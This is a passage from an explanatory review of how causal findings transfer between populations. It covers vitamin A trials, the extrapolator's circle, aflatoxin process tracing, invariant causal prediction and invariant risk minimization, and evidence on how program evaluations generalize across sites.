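Cinelli and Pearl test their method on trials of vitamin A supplements for children. In Aceh, Indonesia, 0.78% of the children who received supplements died, compared with 1.06% of those who did not. In West Java, 4.6% of children without supplements died. Assuming that vitamin A never causes a death, Cinelli and Pearl predicted from the Aceh trial that 3.3% of children with supplements would die in West Java. The West Java trial found 3.2%. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the prediction's 95% interval, 2.5% to 4.4%, was wide enough to include the 4.3% that assuming a constant risk difference would have given.

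The outcome in these trials, death from any cause, was also a poor fit for the model. Vitamin A may prevent deaths from measles but can't prevent deaths from accidents, so the share of all deaths it prevents depends on how common measles is. Cinelli and Pearl therefore advise caution where other causes of death predominate. Huitfeldt and colleagues go further, saying their argument for the risk ratio doesn't apply to deaths from all causes.

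Robertson, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability methods for failure-time outcomes under assumptions for relative effect measures*, provide stronger evidence for Huitfeldt's complaint about measuring every cause. They used an American trial of lung cancer screening to predict deaths among similar smokers in a national survey. Even after they adjusted for age, smoking history, several diseases and other characteristics, predictions from the trial's control group underestimated the six-year risk of death in the survey by about 7 percentage points, so it was clearly wrong to assume that the two groups had equal outcome distributions after adjustment.

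Robertson and colleagues then applied the trial's risk ratios to the survey's death rates and estimated that CT screening lowers the six-year risk of death by 1.23 points. They report that this method matches the baseline risk in the survey, but it has to, because the baseline comes from the survey. Nobody in the survey had been offered CT screening, so the data can't show whether the risk ratio carries over.

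### What each side has shown

Huitfeldt and his co-authors identified a real gap. An analyst who uses only a standard selection diagram has to discard knowledge that would make some effects transportable. Huitfeldt, Goldstein and Swanson had also proved the result about the survival ratio before Cinelli and Pearl replied. But they have less evidence that real treatments behave this way. Huitfeldt and colleagues call their 2021 argument "purely theoretical". They cite good evidence that the risk ratio is stable for treatments that reduce risk, but say that the survival ratio still needs testing for treatments that increase risk. *Mindel C. Sheps* (2022) notes that researchers in fields from entomology to philosophy have independently rediscovered Sheps's idea. This suggests that the idea is a natural way to think about causes, but not that it is true of any particular drug.

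Cinelli and Pearl showed that a structural model can represent this knowledge and that drawing the model helps reveal when the conclusion fails. In a 2019 blog post of the same title, Pearl claimed that selection diagrams are "indispensable" for thinking about how effects vary. That is too strong, since Huitfeldt and colleagues derive the same results without them. The two sides' views have since become more similar, and an appendix to the 2021 paper presents its argument with graphs based on Cinelli and Pearl's.

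Both sides need the equation for the outcome. Cinelli and Pearl explicitly leave aside how scientists learn such an equation. Anyone can open a revolver's cylinder and count the chambers, but for most drugs nobody has identified the switches or checked that they are equally common in both populations.

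## How the differing mechanisms can be known in advance

Every transport formula depends on where the analyst puts the selection nodes. Pearl and Bareinboim treat causal assumptions as inputs that "the investigator is prepared to defend on scientific grounds", and leave the investigator to supply those grounds. Such grounds are hard to find when nobody has run a trial in the target. Philosophers of science have debated this difficulty since the 1990s, at first mostly for animal experiments.

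### The extrapolator's circle

One response is to assume that a finding holds in the target unless somebody has a specific reason to doubt it. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this simple induction in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, objects that ignorance would then make extrapolation easier to justify, because people who know little about a target have few reasons to doubt the finding. Simple induction does work for some very large effects, though few drugs or social programs have effects like that. Reiss (2018), in *Against external validity*, gives the examples of parachutes and beheading, where differences between groups of people are unlikely to matter.

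The analyst therefore needs evidence that source and target are alike, and getting it leads to what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. The argument has four premises:

1. Extrapolating is worthwhile only if we can't readily measure the effect in the target.
2. Source and target may differ in ways that change the effect, so we need evidence that they are alike in the relevant respects.
3. To get this evidence, we have to learn how the treatment works in the target.
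4. Anyone who has learned this already knows the effect in the target.

If all four are true, extrapolation is either unjustified or unnecessary. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, gives the example of a trial in which X affects Y through Z. To confirm that the target has the same mechanism, researchers might have to establish that X affects Z and Z affects Y there. They would then know that X affects Y in the target and wouldn't need the trial.

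Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks used this kind of reasoning against animal research in the 1990s. Reiss notes that no animal resembles humans in every relevant respect, so requiring this would rule out learning about humans from any animal.

The last two premises are weaker than they look. We can have good reason to think two mechanisms are the same without knowing how either works, as with two revolvers from the same production line. Biologists similarly rely on common descent for mechanisms that evolution has largely preserved, although Trott points out that this may not help with a new synthetic compound. And knowing that a drug works in New York doesn't tell us how well it works there, so we can still learn the size of the effect from the trial if the relevant mechanisms are the same.

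### Comparative process tracing

Steel accepts that we need some evidence about the target but denies that we need to know the target's whole mechanism. In his method, comparative process tracing, researchers first work out the mechanism in the source, stage by stage. They then identify the stages where the target is likely to differ in a way that would matter, and compare source and target only at those stages or at a later stage where any such difference would show up.

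Suppose the mechanism in the source is X → A → B → C → Y, and X can affect Y only through C. If the target differs from the source, it probably differs at A or B. If changing X also changes C in the target, then any differences at A and B didn't stop the effect, so researchers don't have to observe either stage.

Steel's main example is aflatoxins, poisons that molds produce on stored food. They cause liver cancer in rats, but researchers did not find this effect in mice. People who consume aflatoxins also have more liver cancer, but many of them are infected with hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. Deliberately exposing people to aflatoxins would be unethical, so researchers needed to know whether humans are more like rats or like mice.

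Species often differ in how they break down a poison, so researchers compared mice, rats and humans at that stage. In phase I, enzymes convert aflatoxin into other compounds. All three species did this in a similar way, and mice did it fastest. In phase II, the body detoxifies those compounds. Mice did this extremely well, while rats and humans did not.

The next stages supported the comparison with rats. In rat liver cells, the toxic product attached to guanine, one of the four bases in DNA. The damaged cells had unusually many mutations in which a guanine-cytosine pair became an adenine-thymine pair. The same mutations occurred in human cells in the laboratory, and in the activated cancer genes of exposed rats but not of unexposed ones. Steel concludes that the rat is the better model.

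Human cells had more aflatoxin attached to their DNA than rat cells did, so Trott suggests that the size of the effect in rats might be a lower bound for humans. He acknowledges that the argument is weaker because the human cells were in laboratory dishes and the rat cells were in living animals. The argument also assumes that humans are no better than rats at repairing the damage or stopping damaged cells from becoming tumors.

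Represented as a selection diagram, the researchers' reasoning puts a selection node at detoxification, where they checked for a difference, and none at the later stages, where they had no reason to suspect one. They still had to make assumptions, but only about a few stages that biologists knew a good deal about. Reiss objects that even this usually requires more knowledge than scientists have. Scientists often accept that one thing causes another long before they understand the mechanism, and social mechanisms are even harder to trace.

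### Predicting the effect of something new

Khosrowi argues that the aflatoxin case was unusually favorable. People had already eaten contaminated food and developed cancer, and the question was whether aflatoxin was responsible for some of those cases. He calls this attributive extrapolation. Population studies had found more liver cancer among exposed people even after taking hepatitis B into account. Officials who want to know what a new program would do are making a predictive extrapolation, and they have no such data.

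His example is a program that gives away insecticide-treated bed nets to prevent malaria. The nets work only if people hang them over their beds, and some people use them for fishing instead. If nobody in the target has ever received a net, a survey of current behavior can't show what people there would do with one. The marker formula can't be used either, because it requires people in the target who already receive the treatment.

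Reweighting doesn't solve this. Khosrowi distinguishes three levels at which populations can differ: how common the effect modifiers are, how strongly they change the effect, and which variables affect which. Reweighting corrects only for differences at the first level. Suppose an extra year of schooling raises test scores by

b + g × W

where W is the number of hours of extra tutoring a student gets each week. In the source, b is 4 points, g is 1 and W averages 3 hours, so the average effect is 7 points. In the target W averages 1 hour, and reweighting predicts an effect of 5 points. But if other students there mock anyone who needs tutoring, it may lower confidence and scores. With g = −1, the true effect would be 3 points. A selection node at W covers the difference in tutoring hours, but the difference in g requires a node at the test score as well. To estimate g reliably, researchers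 might have to vary both schooling and tutoring in the target, and that experiment would also give them the effect they wanted to predict.

*External Validity: Is There Still a Problem?* argues instead that we already have a satisfactory account of when predictive inferences are good, and that it is a mistake to demand that it also break the circle. This is right about the logic, since a transport formula follows from its diagram whether or not anyone can verify the diagram, but it doesn't help an official who has to decide whether to believe the diagram.

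Khosrowi's own suggestion is more practical. Researchers can test the insecticide on local mosquitoes without handing out any nets, and ask people what they would do with a net. People may be overconfident or say whatever they think will get them a free net, so interviewers should also ask them about their neighbors and compare several sources. The answers could rule out an important difference but are unlikely to show how much malaria the nets would prevent.

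### Support factors

People who hang up their nets are an example of what the philosopher Nancy Cartwright calls support factors, the other conditions a cause needs to produce its effect, as a match needs oxygen to light. A trial measures the average effect with the support factors its participants happened to have, and trial reports usually don't list them.

Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie's 2012 book *Evidence-Based Policy* describes a nutrition project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that gave extra food to young children and taught mothers how to feed them. Malnutrition fell, and the project received much of the credit. Bangladesh then adopted a similar project, but evaluators found little improvement in children's nutrition.

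One explanation is that the project taught mothers about nutrition, but they couldn't always act on what they learned because in many rural Bangladeshi households men did the shopping and the mother-in-law decided who ate what. Some families also gave the extra food to someone else or served it in place of the child's usual meal.

Suppose the lessons improve nutrition for 10% of children in households where the mother controls the food, and for no children in other households. If mothers control the food in 90% of households in one region and 30% in another, the lessons help 9% of children in the first region and 3% in the second. An analyst who knew this could draw a selection node at control of the food and reweight the results, as with age. But if mothers controlled the food in every household in the first region, an analyst couldn't learn from that region's data that control of the food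 mattered.

Cartwright and Hardie recommend describing the cause more generally. Teaching whoever decides what the child eats plays the same causal role in both places, while teaching mothers does not, so the more general description suggests inviting the mothers-in-law. Cartwright and Hardie also recommend imagining that a program has already failed and asking why. These methods partly escape the circle, because a survey can establish who controls the food before any project begins. However, no survey can show that the list of support factors is complete, and the mother-in-law explanation came after the disappointing results. Trials in several countries can reveal factors that nobody thought of.

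A program can also remove its own support factors. Trott recounts a case that Steel takes from the anthropologist James Scott, in which a government irrigation project allowed a Malaysian village to grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first, even the poorest villagers earned more. But landowners now had to harvest quickly, and they found it better to rent combine harvesters than to hire laborers. Wages fell, and landowners had less reason to hold the feasts and pay the bonuses that had secured their workers' loyalty. The project had changed the mechanism that made it beneficial, so a diagram of the village that was correct before the project would have been wrong afterwards.

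### Starting from the target

Reiss thinks researchers get into these difficulties by first establishing a result in a model system, such as a rat, because they trust experiments, and only then asking whether it applies to humans. This gives them two chances to be wrong. Let q be the probability that the result is right for rats and r the probability that the step from rats to humans is right. Reiss argues that studying rats first is worthwhile only if r × q is greater than p, the reliability of the best available study of humans. If r is 0.85 and p is 0.7, q has to be above about 0.82.

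He would begin with a hypothesis about humans, then ask what we would expect to observe if it were true and which other explanations we need to rule out. Animal experiments can still help. The International Agency for Research on Cancer says that every known human carcinogen that researchers have adequately tested in animals causes cancer in at least one species. If a chemical causes cancer in humans, we would therefore expect a positive animal test.

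A positive animal test may be weak evidence that a chemical causes cancer in humans. Suppose 10% of suspected chemicals cause cancer in humans, and all of these also cause it in some animal, as do 30% of the other 90%. A positive test then raises the probability that a chemical causes cancer in humans from 10% to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.27), or 27%.

Researchers can also use animal results to decide what to look for in people. Vinyl chloride, used to make plastic, caused angiosarcoma, a very rare liver tumor, in rats and mice. Doctors later found the same tumor in people exposed to the chemical. Because the tumor is so rare, other causes could hardly explain the association, and researchers didn't have to show that rats and humans process vinyl chloride in the same way.

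This is good advice when there is plenty of evidence from the target, as there was for vinyl chloride. Reiss's arithmetic is less convincing as a general argument, because it treats the two kinds of study as alternatives, while a transport formula combines them. The agency's principle is also an extrapolation, from chemicals that researchers have studied in humans to those they haven't. And the agency itself sometimes considers mechanisms, since it can classify a chemical as probably carcinogenic despite inadequate human data if animal evidence is sufficient and there is strong evidence that the mechanism also operates in humans. But Reiss found that animal evidence very rarely led the agency to raise a classification.

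### Whether causal knowledge is necessary

Machine learning systems often adapt to new conditions without being given a causal diagram, so perhaps one isn't needed. Transportability theory can't settle this, because it assumes that all background knowledge takes the form of causal assumptions. Richens and Everitt (2024) address the question in *Robust agents learn causal world models* with a theorem about agents, meaning anything that chooses actions to achieve a goal.

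The environment in the theorem is a causal network of variables that includes all their common causes. The agent observes some of these variables, makes one decision and receives a utility, a number that measures how well it did. The theorem assumes the following:

- The decision doesn't influence any variable in the environment that affects the utility.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves, so no single policy is best everywhere.
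- The agent does well under every local intervention on the environment, and under every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention fixes a variable or changes its value by a rule that ignores the other variables.
- The agent knows which intervention has taken place.

If the agent always chooses optimally, its choices determine the causal diagram and the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility, except in a negligible set of environments with finely tuned probabilities. If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible utility, its choices determine an approximate model, which may omit weak causal links. For small shortfalls, the model's error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

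A simple bet illustrates the idea of the proof. An agent earns a point for correctly predicting whether a patient will recover. With probability m we give the patient a drug, and otherwise we prevent recovery. If the drug cures a fraction p of patients, the chance of recovery is m × p, so the agent should bet on recovery only when m × p is above one half. If the agent switches its bet at m = 0.625, we can infer that p, the drug's causal effect, must be 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

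Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the theorem to agents whose actions affect the environment, such as a robot in a factory. *General agents contain world models* (2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the agent's goals instead. In that setting, let P be the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another. If the agent achieves every goal of up to n steps with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability, an observer can estimate P from its choices with an error of at most

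√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most about 7.5 percentage points. This result assumes that the agent never randomizes and sees the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, but the guarantee for agents that randomize is weaker and requires δ below one half.

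These theorems don't show an analyst where to put selection nodes. Richens and Everitt assume that the agent knows which shift has occurred, but we don't know this about New York. They chose this assumption because adapting to a known shift is easier, so any knowledge it requires is also necessary when the shift is unknown. Their theorem also concerns agents that cope with every local shift, while an analyst usually cares about one target, which may require much less knowledge. We can't confirm that an agent would do well under every shift without testing it under each one or relying on another extrapolation.

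The theorem does rule out a general shortcut. Richens and Everitt give the example of a program that predicts a label from features. For the program to keep performing well when either the features or the labels shift, its developers need data or assumptions that determine whether the features cause the labels or the reverse. Data from several environments can sometimes show this when data from a single one generally can't, which is one motivation for statistical tests of invariance.

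### What an analyst must know

Before carrying a finding over, an analyst needs to know:

- that the variables mean the same thing in source and target;
- which mechanisms that affect the outcome might differ, with usable data on each of those from the target, and a reason to think that the others are the same;
- which support factors the effect depends on, how common they are in the target, and whether the source included people in similar conditions;
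- whether the intervention, on the planned scale, would change the mechanisms it relies on.

Other things may stay unknown:

- how a mechanism works, if there is good reason to think that it is the same in both populations;
- what happens at earlier stages, if the treatment's whole effect passes through a later stage that researchers can compare, and the question is only whether there is an effect;
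- why people in either population normally take the treatment, if the finding comes from a randomized trial and those reasons don't also change the outcome;
- causes of the outcome that are the same in both populations, or that don't change the effect on the scale the analyst uses.

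## Invariance across environments as evidence

An analyst who can't trace a mechanism in the target may still have data from several other places. If a relation was the same in all of them, it may also hold in the target. In 1944 the economist Trygve Haavelmo explained how this reasoning can go wrong. Suppose we record a car's top speed on a flat, dry road at each position of the gas pedal. The record may be accurate enough to drive by, but it can become wrong as soon as a part of the car wears out, while the laws of friction and thermodynamics still hold.

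Haavelmo described this as a difference in autonomy, a term he took from the economist Ragnar Frisch. A relation is autonomous to the extent that it still holds when other parts of the system change. The relation between pedal and speed has little autonomy because it depends on many other relations holding. Modularity is the assumption that every equation in a structural causal model is autonomous. A regression line may combine several mechanisms, in which case it can change when any one of them does.

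Haavelmo called finding autonomous relations an art that took intuition and factual knowledge. Statisticians have since tried to find them by comparing environments, which are groups of data collected under different conditions, such as different hospitals or years. They call a relation invariant if it is the same in every environment.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use invariance to look for causes. If we know all the direct causes of an outcome, the distribution of the outcome given those causes is the same in every environment that leaves the outcome's own mechanism alone. A set of predictors whose relation to the outcome changes therefore can't be the full set of direct causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, has three steps:

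1. List the candidate predictors of the outcome Y and divide the data by environment.
2. For every set of predictors, including the empty set, test whether its relation to Y is the same in all environments. In a linear model, this means the same regression coefficients and the same spread of errors around the line.
3. Report only the predictors that belong to every set that passed.

Let X₁ be a person's exposure to a toxin, Y the severity of the disease it causes, and X₂ the result of a blood test for the disease. The diagram is X₁ → Y → X₂, with these equations:

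Y = X₁ + noise with variance 1

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 0.5 in hospital A and 2 in hospital B

Exposure has a variance of 1 in both hospitals, so severity has a variance of 2. The slope of Y on X₂ is their covariance divided by the variance of X₂. This slope is 2 / 2.5 = 0.8 in hospital A but 2 / 4 = 0.5 in hospital B, where the test is less precise. The slope of Y on X₁ is 1 in both hospitals.

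Exposure passes, but the method returns no predictors. Severity has the same distribution in both hospitals, so the empty set passes too, and no predictor belongs to every passing set. To identify exposure as a cause, we need hospitals that also differ in their distribution of exposure. The following results assume that exposure has a variance of 3 in hospital B.

| Predictors | Hospital A | Hospital B | Same relation? |
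|---|---|---|---|
| None | Variance of Y is 2 | Variance of Y is 4 | No |
| X₁ | Slope 1 | Slope 1 | Yes |
| X₂ | Slope 0.8 | Slope 0.67 | No |
| X₁ and X₂ | Slopes 0.33 and 0.67 | Slopes 0.67 and 0.33 | No |

Only exposure passes, so the method correctly reports it as a cause.

Tests on real data can make mistakes, but if each test wrongly rejects an invariant set at most 5% of the time, the probability that the method reports no false causes is at least 95%. This is because the full set of direct causes passes its own test at least 95% of the time, and whenever it passes, the predictors common to all passing sets must be among the direct causes. The guarantee therefore holds however many sets the researchers test. When weak tests let more sets pass, the method reports fewer causes, or none.

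Researchers don't need to know what differs between the environments, but those differences must not affect the mechanism that produces the outcome. In a selection diagram, this condition rules out a selection node at Y. If hospital B treated the disease better, severity there would be lower at every level of exposure. The test could then reject the true cause, and the guarantee would no longer apply. Peters and colleagues also mostly assume that no hidden factor influences both the predictors and the outcome. The method therefore needs causal assumptions, although fewer than a full diagram would.

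One of their applications uses experiments in which biologists disabled individual genes. The activity of one gene varied more in these experiments than in ordinary observations, so the empty set failed the test. But among cases where a second gene had the same activity, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The second gene might therefore be a cause of the first, although the method would report it only if every set without it failed.

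In practice the method often reports little or nothing. It also has to test every combination of predictors, which means over a million sets for 20 predictors. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) notes that general methods of this kind all rely on some form of exhaustive search, and asks whether the problem is inherently that hard.

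A set of variables that passes an invariance test may also include more than the direct causes, which matters when someone uses the set to make predictions elsewhere. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) proves that the direct causes are the unique smallest invariant set, but only if the environments meet certain conditions.

### Invariant risk minimization

Testing sets of predictors makes little sense for images, because a single pixel isn't a meaningful cause of anything. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a method for such data in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). A program learns to compute features from the raw input, written Φ(x), and a classifier β that predicts the label from those features. It solves this problem:

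minimize the average error over the training environments,

provided that β is the best possible classifier for Φ(x) in each environment separately

In the earlier example of colored digits, color predicted the label better in one source than in the other, so no classifier that used color would be best in both. The program should therefore learn to ignore color. The exact problem is hard to solve, so in practice the program adds a penalty to the average error. The penalty is zero in an environment if no small change to β would reduce the error there.

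In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analyze when that method works. In their model, each input mixes invariant features, whose relation to the label is fixed, with environmental features, whose relation to the label varies across environments. They assume unlimited data from every training environment, so any failure comes from the method, not from small samples.

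If the mixture is linear and the program learns linear features, the method finds the best invariant predictor when there are more environments than environmental features. When there are only as many environments as environmental features, or fewer, its solution relies on environmental features, and a predictor that uses only those features can have a lower training error than the best invariant one. An image could easily have more environmental features than there are datasets available.

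Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a worse result for the nonlinear case. They show that some predictor nearly solves the penalized problem and behaves almost exactly like the invariant predictor on the training data, but behaves like an ordinary classifier on nearly all inputs from an environment that differs enough from the training environments. If the environmental features' correlation with the label is reversed in that environment, the predictor is almost always wrong. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a predictor, but it means a good score on the training environments can't rule one out.

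Ordinary training should also do well on its own in some situations. A speaker in the dialogue that closes *Invariant Risk Minimization* argues that most supervised learning problems, such as classifying images, are causal, because people look at the input and then produce the label. The relation between input and label is then often stable. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) likewise suggests that neither ordinary training nor invariant risk minimization is clearly better when only the mix of inputs changes, but that invariant risk minimization can do better when some inputs are effects of the label or share a hidden cause with it.

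### Causal predictors on real data

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested whether predictors based on causes do better in new settings. They used 16 tasks, such as predicting income, voting or hospital deaths, each with data from several groups or places. For each task, they used existing research to label some features as causal. A larger "arguably causal" set added features with less certain evidence and features that the outcome might also influence.

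One task was to predict whether a person had been diagnosed with diabetes, with racial groups as the domains. The causal features were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity was only arguably causal because, although it can lead to diabetes, insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. High blood pressure and heart disease counted as effects of diabetes.

In all 16 tasks, predictors that used every available feature were the most accurate, within statistical error, in both the original domain and the new one. In seven tasks, causal features alone were so uninformative that the predictors did little more than guess the most common answer. Predictors that used only causal features also lost significantly more accuracy in the new domain than predictors with all features in seven tasks. They lost less in only one task, where they simply guessed the most common answer. In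 all five tasks that included effects of the outcome as features, adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain.

Automated methods did no better. Invariant risk minimization and four related methods never outperformed ordinary training with the arguably causal features in the eight tasks where Nastl and Hardt could apply these methods. Invariant causal prediction reported a cause in only one of six tasks.

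The comparison was rather unequal in some tasks. For hospital deaths, for example, Nastl and Hardt labeled only 5 of 7,491 features as causal. They acknowledge that their labels only approximate the true causes and that hidden factors may confound the relations. But mislabeling a single feature is unlikely to explain the results, since removing causal features or adding others one at a time rarely changed the conclusion.

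Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the features labeled causal were often unstable. In the income task, the relation of place of birth and race to income varied greatly between domains, while many features labeled non-causal had stable relations. They conclude that the labels were wrong or that unmeasured factors confounded the relations, so the experiment didn't satisfy the theory's assumptions.

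This explains the results well but doesn't make the theory easier to use. Nastl and Hardt could consult research literature to choose the causes, and an analyst with a new problem would usually have no better method. Checking whether a relation is stable in the new domain also requires outcome data from that domain.

Machlanski and colleagues add a simulation in which the causal predictor does best after they reverse the other features' relation to the outcome. But their equation for the outcome includes those other features, so those features are also causes, and reversing the relation changes the outcome's own mechanism. The simulation shows that leaving out unstable features helps, which isn't quite the same as leaving out non-causal ones.

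In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) attribute changes in the relation between variables to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between environments. Suppose nobody recorded income, which affects both diet and the risk of disease. If one region is richer than another, the relation between diet and disease can differ between them even though every mechanism downstream of income is the same. Health insurance may not affect the disease, but it carries information about income, so including it can make predictions more stable. In a selection diagram, S points at income, and conditioning on insurance partly substitutes for conditioning on income, which would block the path from S to the disease.

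*When Shifts Happen*, a later presentation of the work, reports results in new domains using Nastl and Hardt's groups of features. Boosted decision trees were 69.9% accurate with the causal features, 76.7% with the arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all features. A neural network was slightly more accurate with the arguably causal features (73.8%) than with all of them (73.3%). Both models were least accurate with only the causal features.

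*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) reports a similar result for a model trained on patients aged 75 or younger and tested on older ones. The version restricted to direct causes remained accurate, but a version that used all variables did better.

Causal features have done better where researchers knew of an intervention on other predictors or could intervene themselves. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) used gene experiments to predict the activity of a target gene. When the experiment disturbed a gene that correlated strongly with the target but didn't affect it, predictors based on an invariant set made less severe mistakes than predictors trained on all the data together.

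*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) tried to predict whether a language model would answer correctly. Many of the model's internal features predicted this on familiar kinds of input, but very few still did on unfamiliar kinds, and those few were features that affected the model's answers. Researchers can test whether a feature inside a model is a cause by changing it and checking whether the answer changes, whereas Nastl and Hardt had to guess which features were causes.

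All these studies measure predictive accuracy, which is different from testing whether a causal effect transports. A blood test may predict disease very well in every hospital even though changing the test result wouldn't cure anyone.

### From observed to future invariance

The toxin example shows why using all features often works and when it fails. Suppose hospitals A and B use the same blood test, with a noise variance of 0.5, and differ only in their patients' exposure. Exposure alone passes the invariance test, and so does exposure together with the blood test. The larger set also predicts better, with an error variance of 0.33, compared with 1 for exposure alone.

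If hospital C uses the same test, the larger set still predicts better there, however much exposure differs. If C's test has noise variance v, the larger set's errors have variance 1/9 + 4v/9, while the errors of exposure alone still have variance 1. The larger set is therefore still better at v = 1, where its error variance is 0.56, equal at v = 2, and much worse at v = 5, where its error variance is 2.33. According to the theory, the causal predictor has the smallest worst-case error when the changes to the predictors can be arbitrarily large, but when the changes are mild, ignoring the blood test wastes information.

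The analyst could not have foreseen the problem in C using the data from A and B, because the blood test was the same in both. A selection diagram marks each difference among the environments already seen with a selection node at the variable where the difference arises. If a set of predictors is invariant because it blocks every path from those nodes to the outcome, it will also be invariant in a new environment that differs only at the same variables, since there are no new paths to block. A difference at any other variable may open a new path. The data from A and B therefore justify relying on both predictors in a hospital where only exposure differs, but not in one with a new blood test.

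Even when the same mechanism changes, it may change by more than it did between A and B. A relation can look straight over the range of exposures in A and B but curve outside that range. This is the overlap problem again, and it is why invariant risk minimization fails in the nonlinear case in environments far from the training ones.

When a relation holds across several environments, the strength of the evidence depends more on how the environments differed than on how many there were. A hundred tests of a car on flat, dry roads would show the same relation between pedal and speed every time, but they wouldn't show whether it holds on hills. Haavelmo distinguished how long a relation persists, which depends on the changes that happen to occur, from its autonomy, which depends on the changes it would withstand. The same caution applies when a social program succeeds at several sites or a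 finding holds across several sizes of AI model.

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues state in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) that no amount of source data can show whether a set of features will be invariant in the target. In their example, doctors want to predict skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms in a population with a different skin tone. They know that one symptom will look different there but aren't sure about the other. The two causes alone are a safe choice. Adding the second symptom would improve the predictions if it is unaffected and could make them worse if it isn't.

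The doctors can decide by collecting a few diagnoses in the new population. Kostin and colleagues prove, for linear models, that a small sample from the target is sufficient to choose among such candidates if their errors there differ enough. Learning a model from the target alone takes a number of cases proportional to d / ε, where d is the number of features and ε the acceptable excess error. With good candidates and plenty of source data, a number proportional to d can be enough, however small ε is. But if the candidates' errors in the target are too similar to distinguish with the sample, no method can reliably pick the better one. Large shifts make the errors differ more, so causal knowledge helps most when the target is very different from the source.

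## How well program evaluations have generalized across settings

Governments and charities have tested some kinds of social program many times, so economists can check how well results from one place would have predicted results in another. The findings discussed below often suggest where a selection node belongs, although none of the economists drew selection diagrams.

The broadest comparison is Vivalt's *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (2020), which covers 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of program in developing countries, such as bed nets, school meals and small loans. Three quarters of the evaluations were randomized trials. *Generalisability*, a chapter of an online guide to trial design, gives her main results. For a typical program and outcome, using one study's result to predict the direction of a similar study's effect was right 61% of the time, compared with 50%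 by chance. A naive prediction of the effect's size was likely to be wrong by about 249%.

### True variation and sampling error

Even if a program worked equally well everywhere, trials of it would give different estimates because each has a limited number of participants. The variance of the estimates is roughly the variance of the true effects between settings plus the variance due to sampling error. Suppose the estimates from many trials have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and each has a standard error of 3 points. Of the total variance of 25, 9 comes from sampling error and 16 from true differences between settings, so the true effects have a standard deviation of about 4 points.

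When Vivalt (2019) presented her results before publication, she attributed only 9% of the observed variation to sampling error. (Some figures in that version differ from the published ones. The proportion of correctly predicted directions, for example, was 67%.) The other 91% reflects differences in study design as well as differences between places. One evaluation might measure school enrollment after one year and another after three, or one might compare a program with nothing and another with an older program. *Sign congruence, external validity, and replication* shows that comparing two studies' results is informative about external validity only if the studies have essentially the same design.

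Predicting an effect's direction is also harder when the average effect is small. If true effects average 2 points with a standard deviation of 4, about 69% of settings have a positive effect. If they average 8 points with the same standard deviation, about 98% do. In the 2019 version, Vivalt could predict the direction at least 90% of the time for only a few combinations of outcome and program: malaria for bed nets, enrollment for cash payments conditional on school attendance, and attendance for text-message reminders. For most outcomes of microfinance and financial training, the prediction was only slightly better than chance.

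A score close to 50% can therefore mean that effects vary widely or that they are close to zero everywhere. For microcredit, the second explanation seems at least partly right. Rachael Meager's *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (2019) analyzes seven randomized trials, in Bosnia, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia, Morocco and the Philippines. Meager finds that access to loans had little or no average effect on households' businesses and consumption, and attributes about 60% of the observed variation between the trials to sampling error. Someone who predicted little or no effect in an eighth country would probably have been right, even without knowing the effect's sign.

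Meager also found larger effects among households that had run a business before, so a selection node should point at business experience. But the effects among experienced households also varied more across trials, so reweighting by experience wouldn't be enough, and business profits would need a selection node too.

### Explaining the variation

Vivalt (2015), in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Impact Evaluation*, uses a model in which a program's effect depends on a feature of its context. Researchers can adjust for this feature if they have identified and measured it, but it is unclear how often they can do so. The abstract of Vivalt's 2020 article states that accounting for study characteristics can "appreciably" reduce the variation in effects, while the 2019 presentation describes the improvement as modest. For each program and outcome, she picked the one characteristic that best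 fitted the results. For the effect of deworming on children's weight for their height, this reduced the estimated true variance by 72%, but with only five studies, some characteristic will often fit well by chance. For the effect of conditional cash payments on school enrollment, the variance fell by only about 20% across 36 studies.

### Energy reports at 111 sites

Opower, an American company, sends households letters that compare their electricity use with their neighbors' and suggest ways to save. The letters are much the same everywhere, and the company's analysts estimated the savings the same way at every site, so comparing these sites avoids most of the problems of comparing studies with different designs. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, analyzed results from 111 randomized trials of these letters, covering 8.6 million households served by 58 utilities.

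The letters reduced electricity use at every site in the first year, but the reductions ranged from 0.50% to 2.63%. The standard deviation of these results was 0.45 percentage points and the average standard error was 0.18 points, so sampling error accounts for only about a sixth of the variance. The true effects therefore have a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 points, which is large compared with the average saving of 1.31%.

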